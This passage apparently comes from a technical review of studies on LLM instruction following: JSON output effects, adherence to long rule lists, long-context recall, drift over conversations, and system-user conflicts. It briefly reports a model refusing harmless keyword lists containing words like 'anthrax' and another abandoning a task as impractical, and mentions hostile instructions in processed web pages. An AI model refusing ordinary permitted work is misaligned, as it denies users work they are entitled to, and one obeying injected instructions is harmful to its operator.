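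Llama's 25-point loss remains unexplained. Many of the other large losses occurred when a model had to give an answer before reasoning, as GPT-3.5 did when it put the "answer" key first. This could have happened to Llama if the enforced schema left no room for reasoning, but Verma's chapter doesn't list the schema's fields. Llama may also simply perform poorly with a JSON grammar, as GPT-5.4 nano did with XML.

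Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy in JSON, though the evidence on the best ones is thin. Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and its score fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be chance. With thinking turned on, the JSON score was 94.7%. Thinking should help because the format doesn't apply to it. Anthropic's grammar, for example, constrains only the reply. This fits Ku's finding that reasoning models did as well on the LSAT when they were limited to a single-letter reply.

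For a simple extraction task, a developer can enforce a small schema with little worry after checking the model's accuracy. Enforcement slowed generation by only 5% to 21% in Verma's tests. For a hard problem, the model should reason before it fills in the answer, either in its thinking, in an earlier field or in a separate free-text reply. An earlier field works only if the model writes the keys in the intended order. OpenAI's software follows the order in the schema, but Anthropic's moves required keys ahead of optional ones. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

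### Less varied answers

When a request has more than one acceptable answer, asking for a data format can change which one the model picks. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 short prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word". One version of each prompt asked for a one-word reply, and another asked for the word in JSON without enforcing the format. Each model answered each version of each prompt four times, at a requested temperature of 1.

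Parikh measured how unusual each answer was compared with the other models' answers to the same version:

surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match)

An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other answers match it, and 2 bits if a quarter do. (A small correction keeps unique answers from scoring infinity.) The average fell modestly, from 1.80 bits in ordinary chat to 1.58 in JSON. This is roughly the difference between an answer that 29% of the others match and one that 33% match.

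The effect was much larger on "Pick a word". The most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% of replies to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across the whole set, JSON mostly made popular answers more common, and the top answer in chat was also the top answer in JSON for 28 of the 31 prompts.

Only six models changed significantly when Parikh tested them one at a time, and all six moved towards the common answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had given some of the most unusual answers in chat, fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32. A few models also developed new default answers in JSON. For example, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in 20 chat replies but named it in all 20 JSON replies.

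The measure compares models with each other, so it doesn't show that one model repeats itself more. The number of different answers a model gave, divided by the number of times it answered, fell only from 0.42 to 0.39, so a person who uses one model may notice little change. The loss matters more to someone who combines answers from several models, for instance to simulate a survey.

Asking for XML narrowed the answers about as much as asking for JSON. YAML and CSV (a plain format for tables) had no significant effect overall, and asking for the answer in square brackets made the answers slightly more varied. Parikh suggests that JSON and XML narrow the answers mainly because models learn to answer in those formats when they are trained to use tools. The experiment used only one wording for each format, so other wordings might have different effects.

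On the 36 models that supported schema enforcement, the variety of answers averaged 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 with a request for JSON and 1.53 with an enforced schema. Nearly all of the loss of variety therefore came from asking for JSON rather than enforcing it, whatever enforcement does to accuracy.

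## System prompts with many rules or much background

A JSON schema sets one requirement that software can enforce, whereas a company's system prompt may contain dozens of rules about tone, length, wording and layout, along with pages of background on its products or policies. Models usually follow most rules in a long list but follow all of them much less often.

### From 10 rules to 160

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays that had to follow 10 to 160 rules at once. Every prompt set a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The remaining rules required or banned particular words. Eliav wrote the list in four layouts (Markdown, plain text, prose and a table) and put it either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Each model wrote 20 essays for each combination,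 960 in total, and software checked every rule.

The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule. The last column estimates how often the model followed any single rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | Estimated rate per rule at 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 97.1% |
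| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 94.8% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 94.3% |

At 80 rules, only 4 of 800 essays followed the whole list. At 120 and 160 rules, none did.

The two measures diverge because small failure rates compound, as in the earlier example of ten rules. For N independent rules, each followed with probability p, the general formula is

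p(all N) = pᴺ

A model follows all 80 rules about 45% of the time at p = 0.99 and 1.7% of the time at p = 0.95. To follow all 80 in 90% of its answers, it would need to follow each rule 99.87% of the time. The last column of the table comes from applying the formula in reverse, so its accuracy depends on the assumption that the model follows each rule independently of the others.

The formula doesn't fully explain Eliav's results, because Eliav reports that the collapse at 80 rules also appears when only the five fixed rules are scored. Five rules at 95% each would all hold in 77% of essays, so at least one of the five must have failed very often. The word limit is plausibly the one, because a short essay has to fit in dozens of required words. A model that broke only the word limit, but did so in every essay, would score zero for full compliance while following almost 99% of its rules.

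Moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message helped some models and hurt others. At 160 rules, it raised adherence per rule by 6.6 percentage points for Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, but lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B. Sonnet showed no clear difference. The smallest of these effects may not be real, because Eliav's confidence intervals seem to treat every rule check as independent, although each essay gets 160 checks and one bad essay can fail many of them. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites research showing that correcting for linked questions can make standard errors up to three times as large.

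No layout was reliably best, much as in the tests of shorter prompts. The only large effect was in Gemini, whose adherence was 18.1 points lower with 40 rules written as prose than with plain text. Many of the replies to the prose version contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal check of the rules.

### Whether failures are independent

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested the power formula directly. They gave ten models writing tasks with one to ten compatible rules, such as using a keyword or avoiding commas. For six of the models, they multiplied the success rates of the individual rules and compared the product with the share of answers that followed every rule.

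Predictions of full compliance with ten rules were off by an average of 34 percentage points when they multiplied success rates from single-rule prompts. Using each rule's success rate in prompts with nine other rules reduced the average error to 2 points. Small errors are easier to achieve when full compliance is rare, but the second method was also within 4 points at five rules. Multiplying the rates therefore works well if they come from prompts containing all the rules, but fails if a developer tests each rule alone and assumes that its rate will hold.

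In their programming test, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length in 99% and 97% of programs when it was the only style rule, but in 20% and 2% when five more rules were added. One of the added rules required a licence notice, and the models may have written its text in long lines. If so, the drop was caused by a conflict between two rules and had little to do with the number of rules.

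Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested whether 15 newer models fail rules independently, using up to 12 rules of 36 kinds. The average correlation between failures of two rules was 0.067, where 0 would mean that failing one doesn't predict failing the other. The strongest correlations were between rules that depended on the same feature of the text, so an answer with the wrong number of sentences could break several rules at once.

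The formula can easily mislead, as Vasileva's headline figures also show. At eight rules, the models followed 40.7% of individual rules and all eight in 5.7% of answers, but the formula gives only 0.08% (0.407⁸) for all eight. Most of the gap probably comes from averaging over very different models. For example, if one model follows each rule 90% of the time and another 10%, their average is 50%, and the formula gives 0.4% (0.5⁸), yet the first model alone follows all eight in 43% of its answers. The formula should therefore be applied to one model at a time, ideally with a separate rate for each rule.

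Some models' failures were also less independent than the average suggests. Across all of Vasileva's prompts, Llama 3.1 405B followed 46.4% of rules, but only 12.4% of its answers complied fully. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 42.1% and 39.4%, a gap small enough to suggest that its failures were concentrated in the same answers. Gemini put its answer inside the required tags less than half the time, and when the tags were missing, the software graded the whole reply, including any working that had leaked into it.

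Harada and Vasileva both removed rules that could not be followed together. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, instead combined rules at random, which is closer to what happens when several departments add to one prompt. They found many clashes, such as a request for JSON that was incompatible with nine other rules, including any that required a Markdown heading. With 20 rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5 mini 20%, partly because no answer could follow them all.

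Even among the 216 pairs that a model could satisfy, Anand and Chattaraj report that about 12% failed together more often than they would if the rules were independent, though their 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6% excludes that estimate. Sonnet always obeyed a rule to write exactly five bullet points and a rule to include a section of assumptions when each was the only rule, but it never obeyed both together, perhaps because it listed the assumptions as extra bullets. Other pairs did better together than expected. GPT-5 mini had the fewest clashes of the three models but the lowest score at 20 rules, so clashes can't be the main reason for its decline.

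### Up to 500 keywords

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. Every rule is of the same kind, to include a particular word, so a fall in accuracy can't come from adding harder kinds of rule.

Models still included a smaller share of the required words as the list grew, in three patterns. Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped quickly, from 98% at 10 words to 43.4% at 100 and 8.5% at 500. GPT-4.1 declined more steadily. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its high setting, still included 97.8% at 250 words but only 62.8% at 500. If the words were independent, a rate of 97.8% per word would produce a report with all 250 words only 0.4% of the time.

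The variation between runs gives a rough test of that condition. At 500 words, every run used the same list. If each word succeeded or failed independently, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs would be at most √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points.

| Model | Words included, of 500 | Standard deviation over five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.9% | 2.6 points |
| Grok 3 | 61.9% | 2.7 points |
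| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 1.8 points |
| o3, high setting | 62.8% | 10.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.6% | 14.0 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.7% | 40.4 points |

With only five runs, the first three results are compatible with independence, but the last three are not. In the last three models, something about the whole report, possibly its length, must have affected many words at once. When given 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. Llama's results are so uneven that some of its reports must have included most of the keywords and others very few. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026), which rescored the same data, dropped 52 of 5,993 reports because the keyword list had been pasted into them. A single report like that could produce a spread as large as Llama's.

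A word's place in the list mattered most at medium lengths. When the list had around 150 to 200 words, most models missed more words from the last third than from the first. At 500 words, the misses were spread more evenly. Vasileva found almost no effect of order with 12 rules or fewer. Putting the most important rules first is therefore easy, but it probably does little for an ordinary prompt.

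### The kind of rule matters more than the number

These limits are already out of date for keywords. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a May 2026 rerun by Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems. Older models again left out many of the words when given 500. Newer ones included all 500, so Arize raised the number into the thousands. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words at lengths up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began leaving words out at around 750.

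Some models failed in new ways. Claude Opus 4.7 refused lists that contained words such as "anthrax", even after Arize had started removing risky terms. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole token allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical, a reasonable objection given that the report had to be coherent and include 4,000 required words.

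The evidence doesn't support Arize's conclusion that developers can now write instruction files with 2,000 items and expect the model to follow them, at least not for instructions in general. In Vasileva's test, the same GPT-5.5 was the best of the 15 models, yet it followed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. Her rules included exact sentence counts and sentences that read the same backwards. A model only has to include a required word once, but it has to keep track of a sentence count until the end of the text. Models always got the sentence count right when it was the only rule, but they did so only 54% of the time across all prompts. For required words, the rate fell less, from 98% to 80%.

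Kutomanov tried to define a standard unit, using rules that replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 or 38 such rules, or 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. The unit allows a fair comparison between models, but 95% is again a rate per replacement. If the text used each of 38 rules once and errors were independent, the model would make every replacement correctly only 14% of the time.

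Ordinary business rules are also harder to check than any of these. Harada and colleagues used both software and a model judge to check answers to prompts with ten rules. The software passed 21.3% of answers as following every rule, while the judge passed 65.7%. A developer who relies on a model judge to test a long system prompt may miss most of the answers that break a rule.

### Ways to improve compliance

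Vasileva tested three remedies. Telling the model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Asking it to check and revise its answer raised full compliance by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7. Generating five answers and accepting any that passed helped more, raising compliance by as much as 22 to 24 points on three models. The gain should have been more than 50 points if the attempts were independent, so the models tended to repeat their mistakes. This method also needs software that can recognise a compliant answer.

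Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list once, grouping related rules, merging duplicates and stating which rule takes priority in a conflict. On lists of 8 to 20 rules, the rewritten version raised adherence by 11 points for GPT-5 mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no clear difference for Sonnet. Sorting the rules by type without rewriting them barely helped the two weaker models. The baseline prompts listed the rules in random order, so a carefully written prompt might have gained less.

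Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt once it reaches about 40 rules, such as by splitting the work into steps or checking the answer afterwards. He didn't test whether splitting helps. A developer can also delete rules. Under the formula, cutting a list from 40 rules to 20 at 95% compliance per rule would raise full compliance from 13% to 36%, even if the per-rule rate stays the same.

### Up to 512,000 tokens of background

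Long background requires the model to find a fact in the text rather than satisfy every line of it. For his second experiment, Eliav generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could have seen in training. He gave the models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it in the same four layouts and asked three kinds of question. Some asked for a stated fact, such as the name of a system's star, some included a false figure and asked whether it was right, and some asked for a fact that the text never gave.

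Every model recalled at least 98% of the stated facts in every layout up to 64,000 tokens. Differences appeared at 128,000 tokens, the largest size for three of the models. At that size, Haiku recalled 82% to 87% of the facts from Markdown, prose and tables, but only 38% from plain text, although that version was the shortest. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet did best with plain text (87%) and worst with Markdown and prose (67%), while Gemini stayed at 93% or above in every layout. Each figure comes from 20 questions asked three times, so small gaps mean little.

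These questions are also about as easy as questions on a long text can be, because each one names the thing it asks about and the model can look for a matching name. Kutomanov's review describes an earlier test, NoLiMa, in which the question and the relevant passage shared no key words. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well as they had on short texts. Those models are now old, but the same difficulty arises when a customer describes a problem in different words from the manual.

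The models never invented a fact in their 5,760 answers to questions about missing facts, and they accepted false figures in at most 8.3% of answers in any condition. But they became more likely to refuse to answer. The table shows the share of questions with a false figure to which the model gave no answer either way, usually saying it had too little information.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
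| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

The refusals weaken the result on invented facts, because declining to answer is correct when a fact is missing. Eliav acknowledges that a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. The result is still good news for a company that fears invented policies, but the model may tell a customer who asks about a real policy that there isn't one.

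Eliav links the refusals to each model's practical limit, but Haiku's results don't fit this neatly. At 64,000 tokens, about a third of its advertised window, Haiku recalled nearly every stated fact but refused 70% of the questions that contained a false figure. The form of the question must have mattered along with the length of the text, so a test of a long system prompt should include questions based on customers' mistaken assumptions as well as straightforward ones.

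### AGENTS.md files

Programmers who use coding agents often keep a file called AGENTS.md with their code. It contains instructions and background, such as which commands run the tests and how the project is organised, and the agent software loads it into the prompt for every job. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features.

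They used 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had already written such a file. Those files averaged 641 words. Four agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and a Qwen coding model, attempted each task without a file and with a model-generated one. On the 138 tasks, the agents also made an attempt with the developers' file. A solution succeeded if it passed the project's tests.

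| Author of the file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 300, well-known projects | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Model | 138, lesser-known projects | −2 points | +23% |
| Developers | 138, lesser-known projects | +2.4 points | about +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, such as a true gain of about 6 points from the developers' files. The rise in cost is better established for the generated files, but it may not apply everywhere. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which agents from OpenAI's Codex family worked more efficiently with such files.

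The agents acted on the instructions. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. The background was less useful. Most generated files included an overview of the project, but agents with a file took at least as many steps to reach the code that needed changing as agents without one. An agent can list the folders itself, so an overview adds little that it couldn't quickly find out.

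Tests also measure only part of what these files are for. A developer may want the agent to follow the team's naming conventions or avoid a certain library, and a program can pass every test while breaking both rules. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't cover.

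## System prompts in long conversations and against contrary requests

Most of the tests described so far stopped after one reply. An operator needs the model to follow a system prompt for a whole conversation, including when the user asks for something the prompt rules out. Models often follow the system prompt less closely as a conversation grows, though repeating the instructions usually recovers part of the loss. Models are trained to prioritize the system prompt when a user's request contradicts it, but in tests from early 2025 they often failed to.

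### Two chatbots in conversation

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured drift by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One copy played the user and the other was under test. In one example, the simulated user had a prompt to respond with lots of joy, and the tested copy had one to always reply in French. The simulated user asked about celebrity culture, and the two then talked for eight rounds, each a message and a reply.

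To score the tested copy, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and generated a new reply. A short program scored the reply from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating the probability that it was in French. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts that a program could check this way, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember.

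On average across 200 conversations, the chat version of Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. It also began to follow the simulated user's prompt, which it had never seen, presumably by imitating the style of the messages it received. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its system prompt.

Meta had tried to prevent this drift with a training method called Ghost Attention, described in *Llama 2* (2023). Meta attached an instruction to every user message, generated replies, and then trained the model to reply the same way when the instruction appeared only once. Meta reported that the model stayed consistent for more than 20 turns. Li and colleagues found drift within eight rounds, so consistency evidently depends on the instructions and the conversation partner as well as on training.

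### Attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues suggest that drift happens because the model pays less attention to the system prompt as other text accumulates. At each step, the model divides a fixed total of attention among all the earlier tokens. If it spreads that attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt gets half of it after 100 tokens of conversation and 5% after 1,900.

In practice, models don't spread attention evenly across tokens. Li and colleagues tracked one attention head (one of the parallel attention units in each layer) in Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Length alone can't explain the drop, because the model's reply also adds tokens. The researchers propose that the model's text stays close to the system prompt in activation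 space, while the user's text adds new directions that compete with it.

They also tested a remedy called split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other shares to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 5% becomes about 22%. This reduced drift but also lowered MMLU scores. For a similar drop in MMLU accuracy, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, and repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better later on.

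This is weak evidence that fading attention causes drift, because forcing a model to attend more to any instruction would probably make it follow that instruction more closely, whatever had caused the drift.

### A steady decline or a stable level

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. They measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference for good behaviour, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier. If D is the divergence at turn t, their model of drift is

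D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − δ

Here g is a systematic change that depends on the current divergence, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g lowers large divergences and raises small ones, D settles around a fixed level. For example, if the level is 10 and each turn closes half the gap, a divergence of 2 becomes 6, then 8, then 9.

In one test, a system prompt told the models to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, within a word limit. Over eight turns, the user asked for conflicting changes, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. The researchers fitted a straight line relating the divergence at each turn to its change by the next. A negative slope means that high divergence tends to fall on the next turn, and the divergence at which the line predicts no change is the estimated stable level.

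| Model | Slope | Stable level | Slope with reminders | Stable level with reminders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |

The slopes don't show that anything pulls the models back. If the divergence varied at random around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the expected slope would be −1. Two of the three slopes without reminders are very close to that. A slope of −2.44 contradicts the theory, since it would make each swing about 1.4 times as large as the last. Each line was also fitted to only seven changes.

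Divergence didn't keep growing over these eight turns. But Llama's probabilities differ from GPT-4.1's for many reasons besides the system prompt, and a large constant difference could hide a gradual loss of adherence.

Dongre and colleagues also had models play customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. Reminding the models of their goals at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a model judge's scores from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Elsewhere the paper reports much smaller divergences and higher scores for a similar comparison, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

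A better test of the two accounts would score adherence to the instruction itself over a much longer conversation, and compare it with the same conversation run without a system prompt. If adherence levelled off well above that baseline, the prompt would still be having an effect. Levelling off alone wouldn't show this, because a score between 0 and 1 can't fall forever.

### Copying earlier replies

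A model may also drift because it imitates its own earlier replies. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested this with prepared conversations of up to 50 exchanges. The first message contained one of 28 instructions, such as to respond in bullet points or never to use a certain word. The researchers edited the assistant's replies so that either all or none of them followed the instruction, then checked the model's own answer to a final question.

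On two Gemma models from Google and two Llama 3 models, whether earlier replies had followed the instruction mattered more than where the instruction appeared. Models were much more likely to comply after a history of compliant replies. With the two smaller models, such a history worked about as well without any instruction in the conversation, because the earlier replies served as few-shot examples. Results were best when the earlier replies were compliant and every message repeated the instruction.

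The researchers also inserted a single bad reply near the end of an otherwise compliant conversation, let the model continue for a few exchanges, and then tested it. The table shows how often Gemma 2 27B followed the instruction in this final test.

| Response to a bad reply | 10 exchanges | 25 exchanges | 50 exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.9% | 33.6% | 31.8% |
| Replace it with a corrected version | 76.4% | 40.7% | 40.0% |
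| Repeat the instruction in the next message | 78.9% | 77.5% | 76.4% |
| Summarise the conversation and repeat the instruction | 78.9% | 80.0% | 79.3% |

Correcting the bad reply helped much less than repeating the instruction, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. For Gemma 2 27B, distance from the instruction clearly mattered too. The smaller Gemma 7B showed no decline with length, but it complied only 55% to 58% of the time.

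The kind of instruction also mattered. Without a correction, Gemma 2 27B's compliance with style rules fell from 83.9% at 10 exchanges to 1.5% at 50. Its compliance with security and alignment rules, most of which ban certain words or letters, fell only from 65.3% to 58.0%. Tests of such bans can miss drift, because a model that is no longer influenced by a ban on the word "bomb" will still avoid the word in most conversations.

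Robinette and colleagues put the instructions in user messages, so the figures may not apply to system prompts. Their longest conversations were under 5,000 tokens, which is short for current models, so the drift had little to do with filling the context window.

### When and how to remind a model

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested reminders on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The system prompt gave the model the role of a student with ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four model judges rated the latest stretch on 18 symptoms, for a total score from 0 to 54.

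The researchers varied what the reminder contained and when it arrived. Some conversations had reminders at three fixed points. In others, software sent one whenever the symptom score moved far enough from its first value. The reminder was two sentences telling the model to remember its role, the full role description again, or a correction that another model wrote based on which symptoms had faded.

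| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After a change in score | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full role | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full role | After a change in score | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After a change in score | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

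Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Repeating the full role worked better than the two sentences, which had no significant effect when the role described only moderate symptoms. Sending reminders when the score changed had no clear benefit over sending them at fixed times. It also didn't reduce the number of reminders, because most conversations crossed the threshold often enough to receive more than three reminders of the two general kinds.

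The benefit of a single reminder seems to have been brief. With the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points from one rating to the next when there was no reminder in between, and barely changed when there was one. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the intervals without reminders include the steep drop at the start of each conversation. The software also removed each reminder after one reply, and the benefit might have lasted longer if the reminders had stayed in the conversation.

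The specific correction did best by far, but the comparison favoured it. The model that wrote the corrections saw the ratings for the same 18 symptoms that the judges used for the final score, so it could tell the student exactly which symptoms to display. It isn't clear that the student became more convincing, and no human checked whether it had.

Without reminders, the score fell by roughly 8 points between the first two ratings and about 2.4 points between later ones. The decline slowed, as Dongre and colleagues' account would predict, but it hadn't stopped after 28 messages. Part of the decline may come from the conversation rather than the model. A student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to mention it again, and the judges saw only four messages at a time.

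Reminders can also fail on simple rules. In an example from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), a model told to begin every reply with the letter "r" did so at turn 1 but not at turns 4 or 10. A version that included the instruction in every input also broke the rule at turn 4 but followed it at turn 10.

### Steering activations instead

Editing a model's activations avoids some of these problems, because the software can apply the edit to every token however long the conversation gets. *DIAL* (2026) presents a small add-on network that takes an instruction and a strength setting, and adjusts the activations at one layer as the model writes. The researchers trained it to reproduce the effect of having the instruction in the prompt, at half to twice the normal strength.

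They compared it with prompting on Gemma 2 9B in conversations of ten requests. The model had to work a given concept, such as superhero stories, into its answers. Two model judges scored from 0 to 2 how strongly each answer expressed the concept.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction | – | – | 0.16 |
| Prompt, given once | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Steering at double strength | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
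| Prompt, restated every turn | – | – | 1.27 |
| Prompt restated every turn, plus steering | – | – | 1.62 |

With a single instruction, steering held up much better. By turn 10, the score was barely above the score with no instruction. Drift did seem to level off here, but at a point where the prompt had almost no effect.

The sudden drop at turn 2 suggests another explanation. The instruction was in the first user message, and a model could reasonably assume that a request to mention superheroes applied only to that answer. A system prompt that explicitly covered the whole conversation might have had a longer effect.

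The comparison is also uneven because the software reapplies the steering at every token. A prompt restated every turn is a closer match, and it scored 1.27 at turn 10, compared with 0.69 for steering alone. Combining the two worked best. An operator who can restate the instruction therefore gets most of the benefit without access to the model's internals, though this uses extra tokens.

Steering also weakened over the conversation, probably because the researchers had trained the add-on only on single replies. When they added earlier, unrelated turns to half of the training examples, the add-on's overall score for steering, fluency and answering the request stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns. The original version's score fell to 0.75 by the end.

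### When the user contradicts the system prompt

In Dongre and colleagues' rewriting test, the user kept asking for a style that the system prompt ruled out. A model that broke the rules might have lost track of them or prioritized the user's requests over them. More attention to the system prompt would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

AI companies train chat models to prioritize some instructions over others. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, states that the developer's instructions take precedence over the user's when they conflict. This lets developers build products with limits that users can't remove. If the dinner app's system prompt requires one line per day and a user asks for full recipes, the model should still write one line per day, because the app can't process anything else. If the system prompt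 doesn't mention language, there is no conflict, and the user can ask for the plan in French.

The model learns this order of priority in training. The chat markup identifies the source of each message, but the software doesn't enforce the order the way constrained decoding enforces valid JSON.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested the habit with pairs of instructions that can't both be followed. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences, while the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. Other pairs set English against French, capitals against lower case, or a required word against a ban on it. The researchers combined six kinds of conflict with 100 tasks and tried each pair both ways round, for a total of 1,200 prompts. Software checked which instruction the answer followed.

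The table shows how often six models followed an instruction when nothing conflicted with it, and how often they followed the system prompt's instruction when the user contradicted it. In the last column, the system prompt also included a statement that the model must always follow the constraint.

| Model | No conflict | System prompt against user | With emphasis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |
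| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |

The models could follow these instructions, so the low figures come from the conflict. An answer that combined both requests, such as one in English with a French translation, counted as following neither, so a model that failed to follow the system prompt hadn't necessarily followed the user. Models were also more likely to produce certain outputs, such as one language over another, whether the system prompt or the user had asked for them.

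Some of these failures might be what an operator would want. A system prompt that asks for at least 300 words could be setting a default, and a user who asks for a short answer should perhaps get one. That explanation doesn't apply to the last column, where the system prompt left no room for exceptions and even GPT-4o failed to follow it more than a third of the time. With longer, more realistic wording, GPT-4o followed the emphasized system prompt only 40.7% of the time and Claude 47.5%.

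The models rarely mentioned the conflict. Llama 70B did so most often, in 20.3% of answers, and even then it followed the user's instruction more often than the system prompt's (37.7% to 30.7%). GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12.0% of answers. In those answers, it almost never followed the user's instruction, but about half the time it followed neither instruction.

All six models date from before February 2025, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones. An operator can use the same method on a new model by writing user requests that contradict each important rule and counting how often the model follows the rule. Stating in the system prompt which rules a user may change also helps, since the model otherwise has to infer this. Web pages and documents that a model processes can also contain hostile instructions, so an operator can't rely on the order of priority alone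 to enforce a rule.

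## Two production system prompts changed in 2025: Grok and ChatGPT

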